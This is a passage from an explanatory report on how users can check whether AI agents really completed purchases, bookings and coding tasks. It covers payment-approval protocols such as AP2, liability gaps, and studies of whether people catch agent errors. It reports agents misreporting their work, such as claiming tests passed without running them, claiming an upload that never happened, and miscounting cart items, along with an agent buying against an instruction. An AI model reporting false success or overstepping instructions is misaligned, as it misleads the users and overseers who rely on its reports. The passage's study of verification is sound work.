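A confirmation email also comes from the merchant, but it shows only the order's status when the merchant sent it. Some shops send one email when they receive an order and another when they accept it, so the first proves only that the shop received the order. A missing email proves little, because the agent may have mistyped the address or a spam filter may have caught the message.

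A user can check a booking by entering its reference on the hotel's or airline's site and seeing whether the right booking appears. The reference alone is weak evidence because the agent may have copied it wrongly, as Operator did with long strings of letters. An airline can also hold a reservation without issuing a ticket, so a traveller should look for a ticket number too.

A card authorisation shows that the bank approved an amount for a merchant. It doesn't list the items, so the amount can be right even if the agent ordered the wrong size or booked the wrong date. It is also only a hold on the money, which can remain for a while after an order has failed.

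The user can open a saved file to check it. The modification time helps rule out an older version, but only the contents show whether the work is right.

### Evidence chosen by the agent

A screenshot or summary is weaker than any of these records because the agent decides what to include.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs that the harness had recorded automatically. Across 5,115 sessions with real developers, the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is harmless, since a complete report would be as long as the log. But in some reports, agents claimed results that nothing in the log could have produced. One agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another claimed to have uploaded the changes to a shared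 repository, but the log contained no upload command.

An incomplete report is also only a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

A hotel's confirmation email is independent evidence of a booking, but if the agent reads it for the user, the user has only a second statement from the agent. The agent could have mistaken "we have received your request" for a confirmation, or found an email about last year's stay. A different agent might not repeat the first one's mistake, but the user would still be trusting a summary. It is safer for the agent to find the email and the user to read it.

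### Tying a payment to an approval

Payment companies are building records that an agent can't produce by itself. One system is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sets out these steps for a purchase that the user approves in person:

1. The merchant sends the shopping agent a digitally signed description of the order.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
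3. The user signs two approvals there, one for the order and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the merchant's description, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.
4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment approval before releasing a payment credential. The merchant checks the order approval before completing the sale.
5. The merchant issues a receipt that accepts or rejects the order, and the payment processor issues a signed receipt for the payment.

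This goes further than an ordinary confirmation prompt, because the merchant and the payment companies can verify what the user approved.

The user can also approve limits in advance and let the agent shop alone. The agent then signs the final order with its own key, and the merchant checks the order against those limits.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is similar. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as linking the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. According to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for secure logins, the user must pass a biometric check before the agent can complete a purchase.

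On 12 November 2026, Mastercard and three partners announced that an AI travel agent had bought a real airline ticket this way. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user approved the exact booking and price, and the system would have stopped the payment if the transaction hadn't matched what the user had approved. The airline issued the ticket only after the payment was approved, so the payment record alone couldn't prove that a ticket existed. The purchase was a demonstration, and the companies didn't name the airline or the amount.

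### A missing order and a wrong one

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes in size 42. The agent might report a purchase that never happened, or it might buy size 44.

| Record | No purchase | Size 44 bought |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | "I've ordered your shoes." | "I've ordered your shoes." |
| Order page | No order | An order for size 44 |
| Confirmation email | None | An email, which may or may not give the size |
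| Card account | No charge, or a temporary hold | A charge for the expected amount |
| AP2 approval | Possibly one, if the sale failed after the user approved it | An approval of size 44, or of limits that allow it |
| AP2 order receipt | None, or a rejection | An acceptance |

The card account is useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second.

AP2 protects the user if the agent switches the size after approval, because the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the order. It doesn't help a user who looked at an order for size 44 and approved it without noticing that the size was wrong, and the record is then good evidence against the user. When the agent shops alone, it drafts the limits that the user signs. If it leaves out the size and the user doesn't notice, an order for size 44 passes every check.

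AP2 sends the order receipt to the shopping agent and doesn't describe how the user should see it, so an agent could receive a rejection and still report a purchase. The payment receipt also goes to the company that holds the card details, which could show it to the user directly.

If a browser agent types a card number into an ordinary web shop, none of this applies and the user has only the older records.

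### Documenting a dispute without settling it

Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a harder case in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account. The agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

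AP2 would supply part of that connection. Luitel objects that it doesn't decide who bears the loss, or specify how long companies must keep the evidence and how anyone can retrieve it. AP2's specification puts dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that can be linked across companies.

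Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, promises that Verifiable Intent's audit trail will let everyone resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". That seems plausible for disputes about whether the user approved a particular order, but less likely when the user approved the agent's poor translation of what they wanted, because both sides can agree on every record and still disagree about who should pay.

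The rules on who is liable for an agent's purchases are unsettled. An interviewee in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) called liability "wide open right now" and said companies were negotiating it among themselves. Visa requires platforms that offer agent payments to keep authorisation and transaction records. But according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), following the network's rules doesn't protect a platform from customers' claims that an agent exceeded its authority. In Britain, the consumer group Which? says in *I'm a consumer rights expert* that it isn't yet known whether the usual card protections cover purchases made within an AI platform.

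### Do people notice an agent's mistakes?

All of these checks depend on the user noticing what is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft computer-use agent that shows its steps, screenshots and a final summary. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents.

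In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this after reading it, but the cart in the browser contained two. Another task was to calculate the savings from annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

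The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap only suggests that the checklist works better. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

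The third study tested an improved interface, with a checklist linked to highlighted screenshots, against a version of the existing one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

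The checklist probably contributed to that false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. A neater summary of that account can't replace an outside record.

These tasks mostly involved finding information, and the samples were small. The participants also knew their job was to look for errors, and several said they would put in less effort in everyday life.

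Users can watch the agent work, but they may miss some of its actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one participant hadn't turned on previews of the agent's actions and didn't realise it had put four croissants in the cart.

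Even people who check carefully can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch, much as a confirmation page can hide a wrong date. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, even though the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

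In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. Often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, but neither was likely to expose the problem. Similarly, checking the card charge is unlikely to show a shopper that the agent ordered the wrong size.

### Users who cannot inspect the screen

A blind user cannot check a screenshot unless someone or something describes it, and a language model's description is another account the user has to trust. An order page, email or document is better evidence because a screen reader can read its text directly, if the site or application is accessible.

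In the study by Kodandaram and colleagues, the agent fully completed only 52.5% of the commands that blind users gave it, so the users had good reason to check its work. They asked for agents that would explain what had changed after an action and pause before steps that were hard to verify or undo. The first request addresses false success, but users would still rely on the agent to describe the change correctly.

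### The failures that nobody reports

A company that runs an agent may judge it by complaints and satisfaction ratings. But users can complain about a false report only after they discover it, and many don't discover it in time to affect a rating. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left the hidden mistake in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. If asked at that point, they would probably have said the task was a success.

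A user whose hotel room was never booked may find out only at check-in, weeks after giving the agent a five-star rating, and then blame the hotel. Fewer complaints could therefore mean either that the agent fails less often or that its reports have become more convincing.

Users' next messages don't reveal much either. *Safety Nudges* (2026) examined users' replies to chatbot responses that its software had flagged as risky. The users couldn't see the flags. Only 2.4% of their messages challenged or corrected the response, and 61.6% carried on with no visible change. The study covered chatbots rather than agents, and a flagged response isn't necessarily wrong, but an agent developer who treated a lack of objection as approval would have counted most of these exchanges as fine.

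Failures that users do notice can also disappear from the data. Some of the blind participants stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures, and some never gave the agent sensitive tasks such as banking. If people stop giving an agent the tasks it does badly, its success rate rises even though the agent hasn't improved. To measure false success, a company would have to take a random sample of the tasks the agent reported as finished, including those that drew no complaint, and compare them with the records held by the shop, hotel or airline.
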